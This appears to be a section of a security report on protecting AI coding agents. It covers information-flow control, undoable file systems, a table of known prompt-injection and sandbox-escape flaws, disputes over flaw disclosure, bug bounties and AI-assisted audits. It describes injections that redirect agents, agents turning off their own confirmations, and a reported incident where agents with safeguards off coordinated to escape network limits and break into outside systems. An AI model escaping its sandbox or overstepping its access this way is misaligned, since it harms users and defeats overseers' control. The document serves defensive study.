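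The gap also leaves developers with no basis for deciding whether to build one kind of protection or both. A team could save money by building one well if both kinds stopped the same attacks. The known flaws suggest that they stop different attacks, in which case a team needs both, but nobody has compared them on a common set of attacks.

The review is a preprint by one author, and its evidence for the gaps is mostly that papers don't cite or test one another. Rashidi acknowledges that his search wasn't exhaustive, so he may have missed papers that belong in a category where he lists only one. He published the list of papers, so others can check the categories.

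### Tracking where data came from

An ordinary sandbox controls what an agent can reach, while information-flow control also restricts what the agent can do with data after reading it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to every piece of data to record whether its source is trusted and who may read it.

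The labels follow the data as the agent combines it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted text becomes untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains a prompt injection telling the agent to send private mail to an attacker. FIDES can handle the request as follows:

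1. The planner, a model that chooses the tool calls, reads the user's request, which counts as trusted.
2. A tool fetches the emails. FIDES labels them untrusted and stores them under a variable name. The planner sees the name but not the text.
3. The planner passes the variable to a second, quarantined model, which reads the emails and writes the summary. This model can't call any tools, and its summary stays untrusted.
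4. The planner asks to send the summary to the manager. Before anything leaves, fixed rules check whether the decision and the recipient came from trusted data, or whether every recipient may read the contents.

The injection can spoil the summary, but it can't add a recipient or start another action. If the planner needs to read the emails itself, FIDES allows this but treats all the planner's later decisions as untrusted, so the rules block sensitive actions unless a person approves them.

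CaMeL, an earlier design, is stricter. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), CaMeL separates planning from data processing and runs the plan through an interpreter, which records which values depend on which others and checks the policy at each tool call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on anything the tools return.

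FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks, when its rules were on. Attacks succeeded when the rules were off, so hiding the text from the planner was not enough by itself. The result comes from FIDES's own developers, and AgentDojo covers banking, messaging, travel and office work, not coding.

Coding is a harder case. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that an agent can plan in advance from tasks where it has to see a result before choosing the next step. "Fix the failing test" is the second kind, because the agent must first read the error message and the source code. In a stranger's project, both are untrusted, so a strict system would start asking for approval almost immediately.

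FIDES also treats user messages and tool descriptions as trusted, so it would not have stopped Anthropic's phishing exercise or an attack through a poisoned MCP tool description.

Labels are hard to track through a language model because the model mixes everything it reads, so the system has to assume that every input affected every output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that after a few steps, every piece of data may carry every label, and the labels no longer help. Removing labels more freely would be risky, because text can affect a decision without appearing in the result. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a tool only if an email mentions "urgent". None of the email's text needs to reach the tool, so a system that tracks only copied text would miss the email's influence.

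### File systems that can undo an agent's work

A different approach lets the agent make changes but keeps them provisional. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes this based on its 290 reports of mishandled files. Among cases where the location was clear, 42% involved harm outside the project. Among cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

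The researchers' system, YoloFS, sits between the agent's commands and the real disk:

1. When a command changes, deletes or renames a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. Later commands see the changed version.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
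3. If a command tries to read a protected file, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user. The answer applies to that file whichever program asks for it, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the command.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either keeps or discards them. The agent can't make that decision or change the access rules.

Step 3 is necessary because no file system can undo a leak.

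The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes as part of the task, but the user could still have rejected them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easier to notice than it would be in a large project.

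On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it asked the user an average of 0.4 questions per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9. Codex, using its ordinary sandbox, completed every task and also averaged 0.4 questions. YoloFS's main advantage over such a sandbox is therefore that it can undo changes.

Delaying changes could also interrupt some sandbox escapes. An editor on the host couldn't access or run an altered Python interpreter until the user accepted it. The user would still have to spot the interpreter among many ordinary changes. A subtle backdoor in the source code would be harder to spot, and a tired reviewer might well accept it.

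### Four controls and twelve known cases

The table compares four controls that follow from these arguments. The ratings are an editorial judgement based on the published accounts, and no source has tested the controls on these cases. Each control is rated as if it works and covers the whole agent, including its hooks and tools. "No outgoing network" still allows the connection to the model. The separate machine shares no folders with the developer's computer. "Partly" means the control would have limited the harm.

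| Known case | Settings the agent can't write | No trusted outside process acting on agent output | No outgoing network | Separate machine without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository approved its own MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536) | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| API key went to an address the repository chose (CVE-2026-21852) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Filters misread dangerous commands (CVE-2025-66032) | No | No | Partly | Yes |
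| Copilot turned off its own confirmations (CVE-2025-53773) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Sandboxed code planted hooks (CVE-2026-25725) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Claude Code's edit went to another file (CVE-2026-88968) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cursor ran an altered Python interpreter | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agents could reach Docker's background service | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cowork's virtual machine could reach the whole disk | No | No | Partly | Yes |
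| An empty allowlist opened the network (CVE-2025-66479) | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| A permitted command leaked a key through DNS (CVE-2025-55284) | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Cowork sent documents to an attacker's Anthropic account | No | No | No | No |

The separate machine does best, fully stopping nine attacks, because most of what an attacker wants isn't on it. It only partly stops two leaks because the source code, or a key stored in the project, would still be there. The developer also has to bring the finished code back and run it somewhere, so the machine only delays some attacks.

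For developers who run the agent on their own computer, the second and third controls together would have fully stopped eight of the twelve cases. Protecting the agent's settings would have stopped only two, but it takes little work and barely limits what the user can do.

None of the controls would have stopped the theft of documents from Cowork, because the documents left through the connection the agent needs to reach its model. The empty allowlist is a reason to be cautious about the ratings, because in that case the network restriction itself failed.

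These are published flaws, chosen because they show different kinds of failure, so the counts can't predict what share of future attacks each control would stop.

### Objections and replies

One objection to strict controls is that they make an agent less useful. Kolluri and colleagues report that information-flow systems had reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that this comparison is unfair because it allows the protected agent no human approvals and the unprotected agent an unlimited number. They propose counting how often each system needs a person's approval. By that measure, even a basic information-flow system cut approvals by up to a third without completing fewer tasks.

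Their own agent, Prudentia, goes further and asks the user to vouch for a piece of text once. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email instead of ten separate actions. But a user who vouches for an email containing a hidden instruction has approved the attack as well. The researchers assumed that people would approve the right things, which is doubtful given how people treat permission prompts.

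Ordinary sandboxes can also block legitimate work. Of the 290 file reports, 41 involved a sandbox that did this or left too much exposed inside it. Users who see repeated requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox may turn it off, so a slightly looser sandbox that people leave on could protect more of them than a strict one.

People also make mistakes when they write policies, as Rashidi's fourth gap and Anthropic's figures on overly broad allowlist rules suggest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that people can at least read an explicit rule, test it and tighten it without allowing anything new. This is an advantage over a model's judgement, which can change with the wording of a request. But someone has to read the rules, and individual developers rarely have a colleague to review their settings. Safe defaults from the vendor would probably help more of them than a better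 policy language.

Another objection is that containers and operating-system sandboxes share a kernel with the host. Rashidi points to CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in the widely used container program runc that let a container reach the host's files. The flaw was not in the kernel, but it shows that standard isolation software can fail too. He also cites a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited known weaknesses in containers, including kernel flaws.

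The usual way to avoid sharing the host's kernel is to run the agent in a virtual machine with its own kernel. This works only if the virtual machine doesn't also share the host's disk, and Cowork's did. The shared kernel has so far been a smaller problem for coding agents, because the published escapes from Claude Code and Cursor didn't need a kernel flaw.

That could change as models get better at finding flaws, and some critics doubt that any sandbox will contain a sufficiently capable model. The main evidence is a 2026 incident at OpenAI during internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards off. With no outside attacker directing them, agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared package service and used it to get past their network restrictions. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator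 access to an OpenAI research cluster.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the sandbox was incomplete. The package service could make outside requests for the agents, and every agent could write to it. This is a fair account of what went wrong, but anyone can describe an escape afterwards as a failure to apply a principle. The account doesn't show that a development team could have found every such route beforehand. The attack on Cline also went through a shared service, a cache, so a sandbox test needs to cover every service the confined agent can write to.

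## How developers respond to reported flaws

When an outsider reports a flaw, the developer has to decide whether it counts as a vulnerability, how to fix it and what to tell users. Most public arguments are about which reports deserve a fix and how much developers should tell users afterwards.

### The path of a report

The security contact file on Anthropic's website sends researchers to a form on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for many companies. A HackerOne user called philts reported the symbolic link flaw in Claude Code's sandbox (CVE-2026-39861). The bug bounty rules that Anthropic posted on 7 May 2026 came slightly later, but they describe most of the usual stages:

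1. The researcher submits steps to reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration. Anthropic may close purely theoretical reports.
2. Anthropic acknowledges the report within three business days. Its staff then triage it, which means they try to reproduce the flaw, look for earlier reports of it and decide whether it is a vulnerability.
3. Developers write and release a fix. The symbolic link fix was in version 2.1.64.
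4. If Anthropic publishes an advisory, it credits the researcher, and the flaw usually gets a CVE.

Only part of this timeline is public for philts's report. GitLab dates its notice to 21 April 2026. Anthropic shipped version 2.1.88 on 31 March, so 2.1.64 must have come out earlier, and users had at least three weeks to update before the notice appeared. Such a delay can protect users, because attackers can also use an advisory to find the flaw. HackerOne's *Is Public Disclosure Right For You?* mentions hardware companies that wait months after a fix for the same reason. The notice doesn't give the date of the original report, so outsiders can't work out how long Anthropic took to fix the flaw.

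Anthropic asks researchers to keep a flaw secret until it confirms in writing that they may publish. Its rules set no deadline for that confirmation or for a fix. Anthropic has 30- and 45-day targets for flaws it reports to others, but these generally don't apply to reports it receives.

Developers may also close a report as a duplicate during triage. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. In May it warned that it would probably close many reports of bypasses of Claude Code's command approval as duplicates, because it was already working on a broader fix. Fixing a whole class of flaws together may be sensible, but researchers usually can't check what a company already knew.

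### The dispute over silent fixes

Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported both of the flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox described earlier. In one, an empty allowlist opened the network, and in the other, a malformed host name got past the filter. Anthropic fixed both without publishing an advisory for Claude Code. The empty-allowlist flaw has a CVE, but it names sandbox-runtime, the library inside Claude Code. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Guan asked for a CVE for Claude Code itself and that Anthropic refused, saying, "The root cause is in the library."

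Guan argues that a broken sandbox is worse than none because its user believes they have a boundary. Such a user may let an agent work unattended on a machine full of credentials. He advises anyone who used a wildcard allowlist on such a machine to assume that a theft may have occurred during the five and a half months before the host-name fix. People can't follow that advice unless they hear about the flaw, and most Claude Code users have probably never heard of sandbox-runtime, so they are unlikely to look for its CVE.

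Anthropic has a good defense of the timing of its host-name fix, because it had repaired the library's public code and updated Claude Code before Guan's report, a timeline Guan accepts. Because the code is public, outsiders can also check Anthropic's reason for closing his report as a duplicate, which is rarely possible when a company says it found a flaw first.

The argument for assigning the CVE to the library is also reasonable. Developers often use one CVE for a flaw in shared code, since a flaw in a popular library could otherwise lead to hundreds of CVEs. Other developers who build on sandbox-runtime also had to be told that the flaw was in the library. Anthropic made the library open source, which let outsiders inspect the sandbox, and two of them independently found the empty-allowlist flaw.

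Automatic updates are probably the strongest reason to doubt that silence did much harm. Most people don't read advisories, but Claude Code's standard installation updates itself, so its users get the fix anyway. Anthropic has also forced users off old versions after an earlier flaw. A detailed notice might mainly help attackers find machines that haven't updated.

An update can't recover a key that has already leaked, though. Someone whose key leaked in January needed to cancel it, and would not have learned this by installing a new version in March. Companies that keep their staff on a fixed version also need a reason to update. Public code is a poor way to give them one, because attackers can read it too. An attacker who followed changes to the library could have learned of the host-name flaw in the four days between the public fix and the Claude Code release.

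Guan now says that developers can reasonably disagree about CVEs but must publish an advisory. He has the better case on this narrower point, because Anthropic already publishes notices for other Claude Code flaws in which it tells users on automatic updates that they have the fix. Doing the same here would have taken little effort.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Developers commonly reject a report if the attack requires as much access as it would give the attacker. Someone who can run programs as the user can already read that user's files, so another way to reach those files adds little. Without this rule, security staff would spend much of their time on reports of flaws that make nobody less safe.

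The rule depends on comparing what the attacker has at the start with what they gain:

| Report | Where the attacker starts | What the attacker gains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armadin, on Cowork for Windows | A program on the user's computer | Control of the virtual machine, without its network limits | Anthropic rejected it |
| CVE-2026-7574, on Cowork for macOS | A program on the user's computer | Code that runs whenever the virtual machine starts | It received a CVE |
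| SharedRoot, on Cowork for macOS | A command inside the virtual machine | The user's files across the Mac | Anthropic closed it as informative |
| Zero Day Initiative, on Codex | A hostile repository that the user opens in Codex | Code that runs outside the sandbox with the user's access | OpenAI rejected it |

Armadin's report fits the usual reason for rejection fairly well. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), the firm reported its findings on 20 March, and Anthropic replied four days later that an attacker would already need to be able to run code on the host. But Cowork's Windows service checks that any program contacting it comes from Anthropic, which would have little purpose if Anthropic trusted every program on the computer. The similar macOS flaw also received a CVE, and Anthropic's May rules don't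 explicitly exclude attacks that start on the host.

The argument is weaker for a coding agent because it routinely runs code written by strangers. With ordinary software, an attacker who can run a program on the host has usually broken in already. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a prompt injection could start a program with the user's full access. Armadin's attack begins from that point. Cowork's virtual machine would then mainly help the attacker hide, so Anthropic's decision is easier to defend for an individual user than for a company that monitors its computers.

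SharedRoot is harder to dismiss because the attack starts inside the virtual machine, where Cowork normally runs the agent's code. Anthropic closed the report as informative, a status for useful reports of flaws that a company doesn't plan to fix. But in describing Cowork's design, Anthropic says that the virtual machine exists partly in case Claude misbehaves, and that a compromised Claude should be able to reach only the user's chosen folder unless the user adds connectors. By that standard, SharedRoot breaks a security boundary because it lets the agent read the rest of the Mac.

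The Hacker News doesn't give Anthropic's reasons for closing the report. Anthropic may have closed it because the kernel flaw was in Linux, which Anthropic doesn't maintain, and because new sessions now run in the cloud by default. Its bounty also excludes widely publicised flaws that have had a patch for less than 30 days, and that rule may have applied here. The rule could justify refusing a payment, but not leaving the whole disk shared for people who choose local sessions, since Anthropic could change the sharing without waiting for Linux developers.

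OpenAI's handling of the Codex report also mixes up payment and repair. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) includes an unusually full log from the programme, which the security company TrendAI runs:

- On 24 February, the programme reported the flaw, and OpenAI acknowledged it the next day.
- On 6 April, OpenAI said it could reproduce the behaviour.
- On 13 April, OpenAI rejected the report as outside its bounty's scope. The programme replied that it doesn't accept bounties and asked for a date for the fix. OpenAI then said the flaw was not in the default Codex product.
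- On 28 April, the programme published a notice that listed no fix.

The scope of a bounty determines who gets paid, so citing it was a poor answer to a group that wanted no money. The point about the default product is better because a flaw in an optional feature exposes fewer people, but those who use the feature still need to know about the flaw. Opening an unfamiliar repository is also an ordinary way to use a coding agent, and Anthropic accepted reports of several sandbox escapes that could start that way.

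Under its May rules, Anthropic holds users responsible if they let Claude Code accept edits automatically and other software then runs a file that Claude Code changed in the working folder. Cursor treated a similar case, in which its editor ran a Python interpreter that the agent had altered, as a vulnerability. Anthropic's position was easier to defend when users had to choose automatic edits. Since August, auto mode has allowed most edits inside the project by default. The May rule mentions only the older mode, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would apply it to people who never changed the setting.

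### What bounties cover

A developer's bug bounty rules affect where researchers spend their time. For coding agents, an important question is whether a prompt injection qualifies for a bounty by itself or only if it leads to further harm.

OpenAI (2026) opened a second bug bounty on 25 March 2026 for safety problems that may not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. A prompt injection qualifies if, at least half the time, it makes an agent take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. Jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, are out of scope. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* adds that the programme covers Codex and pays up to $7,500.

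The 50% threshold spares OpenAI's staff from chasing results they can't repeat, but it is a bad measure of danger. An injection that works one time in five would fail the test but could still reach many developers through a popular package. As models get better at resisting injection, more of the attacks that remain will fall below the threshold.

Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports when it announced a dedicated programme for them in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. The programme put security flaws and abuse problems under one set of rules, whereas OpenAI keeps two programmes and moves reports between them. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of injections that qualify, both of which involve harm beyond a change in the model's answer. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's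 email to the attacker.

Anthropic's May rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and direct researchers to a separate address for safety problems. They don't mention prompt injection, but according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic now accepts reports of data theft by this method, after Rehberger demonstrated such a theft. This scope is broader than that of the older disclosure policy from Anthropic (2026), which covered internet-facing systems, excluded adversarial testing of models, and closed to new reports on 7 May.

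Bounties can be small even for serious flaws. Under its rules, Anthropic offers $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk, and it treats most flaws in GitHub workflows as less important than flaws in its core products. These rules came after Guan received $100 for his attack on Claude Code Security Review, but they suggest why a flaw rated critical can earn a low bounty.

Microsoft and Cursor have fixed flaws that let a prompt injection cause further harm, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid a bounty for Guan's attack on Copilot's agent. These decisions show what the companies have accepted in practice, which may differ from their formal bounty terms.

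Researchers can also report flaws to 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI products, instead of the developer's own programme. 0DIN covers Cursor, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Antigravity and others. It pays according to what the attack does to the application, from $2,500 to $7,500 for unauthorised changes to data and from $5,000 to $15,000 for running commands or code.

### What users need from an advisory

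An advisory should let users work out whether a flaw affected them, what to do now and whether an attacker may already have taken or changed something. The table shows whether GitLab's copies of the symbolic link and empty-allowlist notices meet these criteria.

| What the user needs to know | Symbolic link flaw (CVE-2026-39861) | Empty allowlist (CVE-2025-66479) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code | sandbox-runtime, with no mention of Claude Code |
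| First fixed version | 2.1.64 | 0.0.16 of the library; no Claude Code version |
| Settings at risk | The sandbox, with no operating system specified | A sandbox policy without any allowed domains |
| Possible harm | Files changed outside the project, perhaps leading to code running there | Network requests from inside the sandbox |
| What an attacker needs | Hostile text that triggers code in the sandbox | Code in the sandbox |
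| What to do | Update, unless automatic updates have already done it | Nothing specific for Claude Code users |
| Signs of past harm | None given | None given |

The symbolic link notice is good enough for deciding whether to update, but it is less useful to someone who ran a vulnerable version for weeks, because it omits when the flaw first appeared, whether anyone had exploited it and which files to inspect.

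The empty-allowlist notice does not tell Claude Code users that the product contains the affected library or which release fixed it. Readers could also take "a policy with no allowed domains" to mean that the user had never set up network rules, when the people most affected had chosen to block everything. The notice does not suggest that they replace their keys.

OSV's *CVE-2025-59532*, a notice about an earlier Codex flaw, handles a similar problem better by listing the fixed version of each affected product under one CVE. The flaw let the model influence which folder the sandbox treated as its boundary, in both Codex's command-line tool and its editor extension. The notice lists version 0.39.0 as the fix for the command-line tool and 0.4.12 as the fix for the extension. Anthropic could likewise have kept its single CVE for sandbox-runtime and added a sentence naming Claude Code and its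 first safe version.

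## Why developers audit their own software and what the audits find

Attackers and defenders can both use AI models to search code quickly and at low cost, so makers of coding agents can no longer safely assume that a subtle flaw will stay hidden until a skilled person spends days looking for it. Developers who audit their own products can also use their full source code and design documents. However, most published results come from audits of open-source software, and very few figures are specific to coding agents.

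### How cheap the search has become

Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). That is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release with that model.

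The person running the search may not need much expertise. Anthropic says that engineers without formal security training have asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had results by morning.

Anthropic restricted access to the model for this reason, but weaker models can do some of the same work. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test by AISLE, a company that hunts for bugs with AI. AISLE showed eight other models code from Anthropic's published examples, and all eight spotted a memory flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One was a small open model that costs $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). AISLE had already isolated the function containing the flaw, which made the task much easier than searching an entire operating system. The results were also uneven, since one model that had recognised the FreeBSD flaw called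 vulnerable OpenBSD code safe.

A full search costs more. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) puts the price of finding a vulnerability worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that it will be serious. A criminal group could afford that for a flaw in a program that runs on many developers' machines.

The models also find different kinds of bugs than older automated tools do. A fuzzer feeds a program malformed input until something breaks, so it misses bugs that let the program keep running but make it do the wrong thing. Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, built an AI system called NOVA that reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects over two months. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), only 8% were of kinds that fuzzers handle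 well. The rest included missing permission checks and file paths that lead out of a permitted folder.

Most of the published flaws in coding agents also don't cause crashes. Claude Code, for example, did not crash when it treated an empty allowlist as permission to reach any site. The 92% share warrants some caution because Unit 42 had not named any affected projects when it announced the total. False alarms could inflate the share as well as the total, since a missing permission check is harder to confirm than a crash.

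### How a model-led audit proceeds

A logic bug breaks a rule that the software should obey, and developers often never write that rule down. Security researchers call such a rule an invariant. The empty-allowlist flaw, which Anthropic fixed in 2025, can illustrate how a model might find a bug of this kind:

1. The model reads the code that turns the user's list of permitted sites into network restrictions.
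2. It infers a rule that the code should obey. Here the rule could be that removing a site from the list never gives a command access to more sites.
3. It forms a hypothesis about how the code could break the rule. One check decides both whether to start the proxy and whether to restrict the network, so an empty list might switch off both.
4. It tests the hypothesis by setting an empty list and trying to open a website.
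5. A person confirms that the behaviour is a flaw, judges how serious it is and looks for earlier reports of it.

Fuzzing doesn't require steps 2 and 3, because a crash indicates a problem in almost any program. Researchers call a test that detects misbehaviour an oracle. Logic bugs have no general oracle, so the auditor has to work out what counts as misbehaviour in each program.

### Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs

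Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compares ways of using models for this work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the set-up and results.

The team collected 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd and Brotli. For each bug, the model received the unfixed code and had to produce an input that made the old and fixed versions behave differently. It had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each. In the blind setting it had only the source code, while in the informed setting the researchers also told it the rule the code broke.

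They tried four methods with Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests whether suspected flaws are real, much as in the steps above. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to show that the code follows its rules and looks for the point where the argument fails. The other two methods combine the model with older tools. One uses a fuzzer, and the other uses a symbolic execution engine, which works out mathematically which inputs lead to which results.

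| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 2 (the model found 13 by reading, but the engine confirmed only 2) |

The model found far more bugs, nearly all of them, when it was told what the code was supposed to guarantee, so the hard part was working out what to suspect. Developers of coding agents can apply this result because they know what their sandboxes are supposed to guarantee and can write it down for the model. Attackers can also learn some of these rules from public documentation.

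The team also ran the blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

A newer model might do better partly because it remembers the bugs from its training data. To check this, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed after that. Sonnet 5 claimed to recall three, but it claimed to remember invented bugs about as often as real ones.

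Nine of the bugs were unfamiliar to every model. In code review, Sonnet 4.5 found none of these, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Mythos 5.2 must therefore have found ten of the other twelve. Memory probably helped it with those better-known bugs, although they may also have been easier to find. The improvement on the unfamiliar bugs looks real, but the sample is small.

The scoring let a model submit many inputs and required only one to work, so the results don't show how many wrong suspicions a person would have to check in practice. The test programs are also easier to judge than a coding agent, because each one takes an input and produces an output that the researchers can compare. A sandbox's security, by contrast, depends on how it interacts with git, the shell, the editor and the operating system.

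Anthropic's search for new bugs also found some in harder targets. Code review found a flaw in macOS that could let a local user gain administrator access, and another that could let a security chip run unverified firmware. Informal proofs revealed more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs can run safely inside the kernel. All of this code enforces a security boundary, as a sandbox does.

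### Auditing settings as well as code

Anthropic has also used Claude to look for places where software exposes more than it needs to. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* reports 493 such issues in 25 open-source projects. Claude found 162 security-sensitive combinations of settings that the software accepted with no error, warning or documentation of their combined effect. In 94 of them, one setting switched off a protection.

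In four unrelated projects, for example, an administrator could block a computer by its host name, but the block worked only if a separate name-lookup setting was on. With that setting off, the server compared the name with a numerical address, found no match and let the connection through. In another project, nobody had noticed for 21 years that two settings conflicted.

This kind of audit seems well suited to coding agents, which combine settings from the user, the organisation and the repository. All 11 projects that meant to restrict functions to logged-in users also had code that anyone could reach without logging in. Anthropic said this code wasn't immediately exploitable by itself. Claude Code had a similar fault that was exploitable. It acted on a repository's settings before the user had answered the trust dialog.

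An audit can also check whether a fix works. OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, processed some experimental cryptographic keys before checking whether the administrator allowed them. Its maintainers moved the check, but Claude then found two ways around it, which the maintainers closed in the next version. Noma likewise found a gap in Anthropic's first fix for SneakPeek. A developer that audits its own fixes could shorten its users' exposure by a few weeks.

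### Why checking and patching take longer than finding

Anthropic's figures for Project Glasswing's open-source work show where the findings pile up. Help Net Security gives these counts as of 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the project began:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Mythos Preview produced | 23,019 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 1,900 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 1,726 |
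| Reports that went to maintainers | 1,596 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 |
| Fixes in the projects' code | 97 |

Most of the reports (1,129) went straight to maintainers who had asked to receive them before the outside review. Fixes were bound to be few so soon after the project began, but time alone won't clear the backlog of 21,119 unreviewed candidates.

In an earlier study, Anthropic had three experts review each high-priority bug, which took an average of an hour per bug. The team dropped a bug if any expert doubted it, and checked the rest again before reporting them. Even at an hour each, the unreviewed candidates would take one person more than ten years of full-time work. Less careful checking would shift that work to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

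About 91% of the reviewed candidates were real. Echo, the software security company that compiled the figures, points out that the reviewers probably didn't get a random sample. If Anthropic sent the most promising candidates first, a larger share of the remaining ones will be false alarms.

People also have to correct the severity ratings. Among the 27 findings with CVEs, Mythos rated eight as critical, but maintainers and independent scorers kept that rating for only one. Temporal Server's maintainers scored one flaw 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model that reads only source code can easily miss such a condition. Triage staff at companies that make coding agents likewise have to determine what access an attacker starts with.

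Models can also write patches, but these need checking too. Researchers at Northwestern University tested coding agents on 112 real security bugs and ran the agents' patches against the tests that each project's maintainers had written for the real fix. The newest model stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). Some patches blocked one route to the crash but left the flaw in place. Others broke the program's handling of inputs it was supposed to accept. The 61% figure may be slightly too low, because a clash between test files caused at least one correct fix to fail.

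A company that audits its own coding agent avoids part of this delay because its staff know the code and can ship an update without waiting for a volunteer. They still have to avoid breaking legitimate uses, which for a sandbox include running thousands of build tools that the developers have never seen.

Mathematical proof could eventually replace some of the searching for flaws. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A proof rules out every violation of the property it covers, whereas an audit can miss some. But somebody has to choose the property and state it correctly. For example, Cursor's editor ran a Python interpreter that the agent had altered inside the project. A proof that sandboxed commands can't write outside the project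 would not have prevented this.

### Anthropic's 18,000 internal fixes

The largest published figure for a company's audit of its own systems comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has "found and fixed over 18,000 security issues" in its internal systems. The essay lists this among the steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily, and calls for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing of advanced AI. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes the passage containing the figure.

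Amodei's figure covers internal systems, so it is not a count of flaws in Claude Code. The passage doesn't define a security issue or give severities, so an outdated component on a test server could count the same as a flaw that exposes customers' data. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the total. It appears in an essay meant to show that Anthropic acts on its own principles, so the company had a reason to choose an impressive number.

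The number still gives a sense of scale, since Amodei says it is typical of what AI searches are finding across the industry. A post on Birchtree, a personal blog, agrees and says that other companies have found more, but it names none of them. Cloudflare's figures are more informative because they include severity. The Decoder reports that the company found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview and rated 400 of them high or critical.

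Microsoft has also faced a surge in discovered flaws. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of the company's engineers and managers meeting in mid-May as it raced to fix weaknesses that an AI model had found in its code. Neither this account nor Cloudflare's is about a coding agent, so a developer choosing between Claude Code, Copilot, Codex and Cursor can't use these totals to tell which maker has audited its agent most thoroughly.

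### Checking the public ledger

Anthropic's open-source work is easier to examine than its internal fixes because the company keeps a public ledger of its open-source findings. It first publishes a hash of each report, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the full text. When it later releases the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves that Anthropic had the report when it published the hash, but not that the report is correct.

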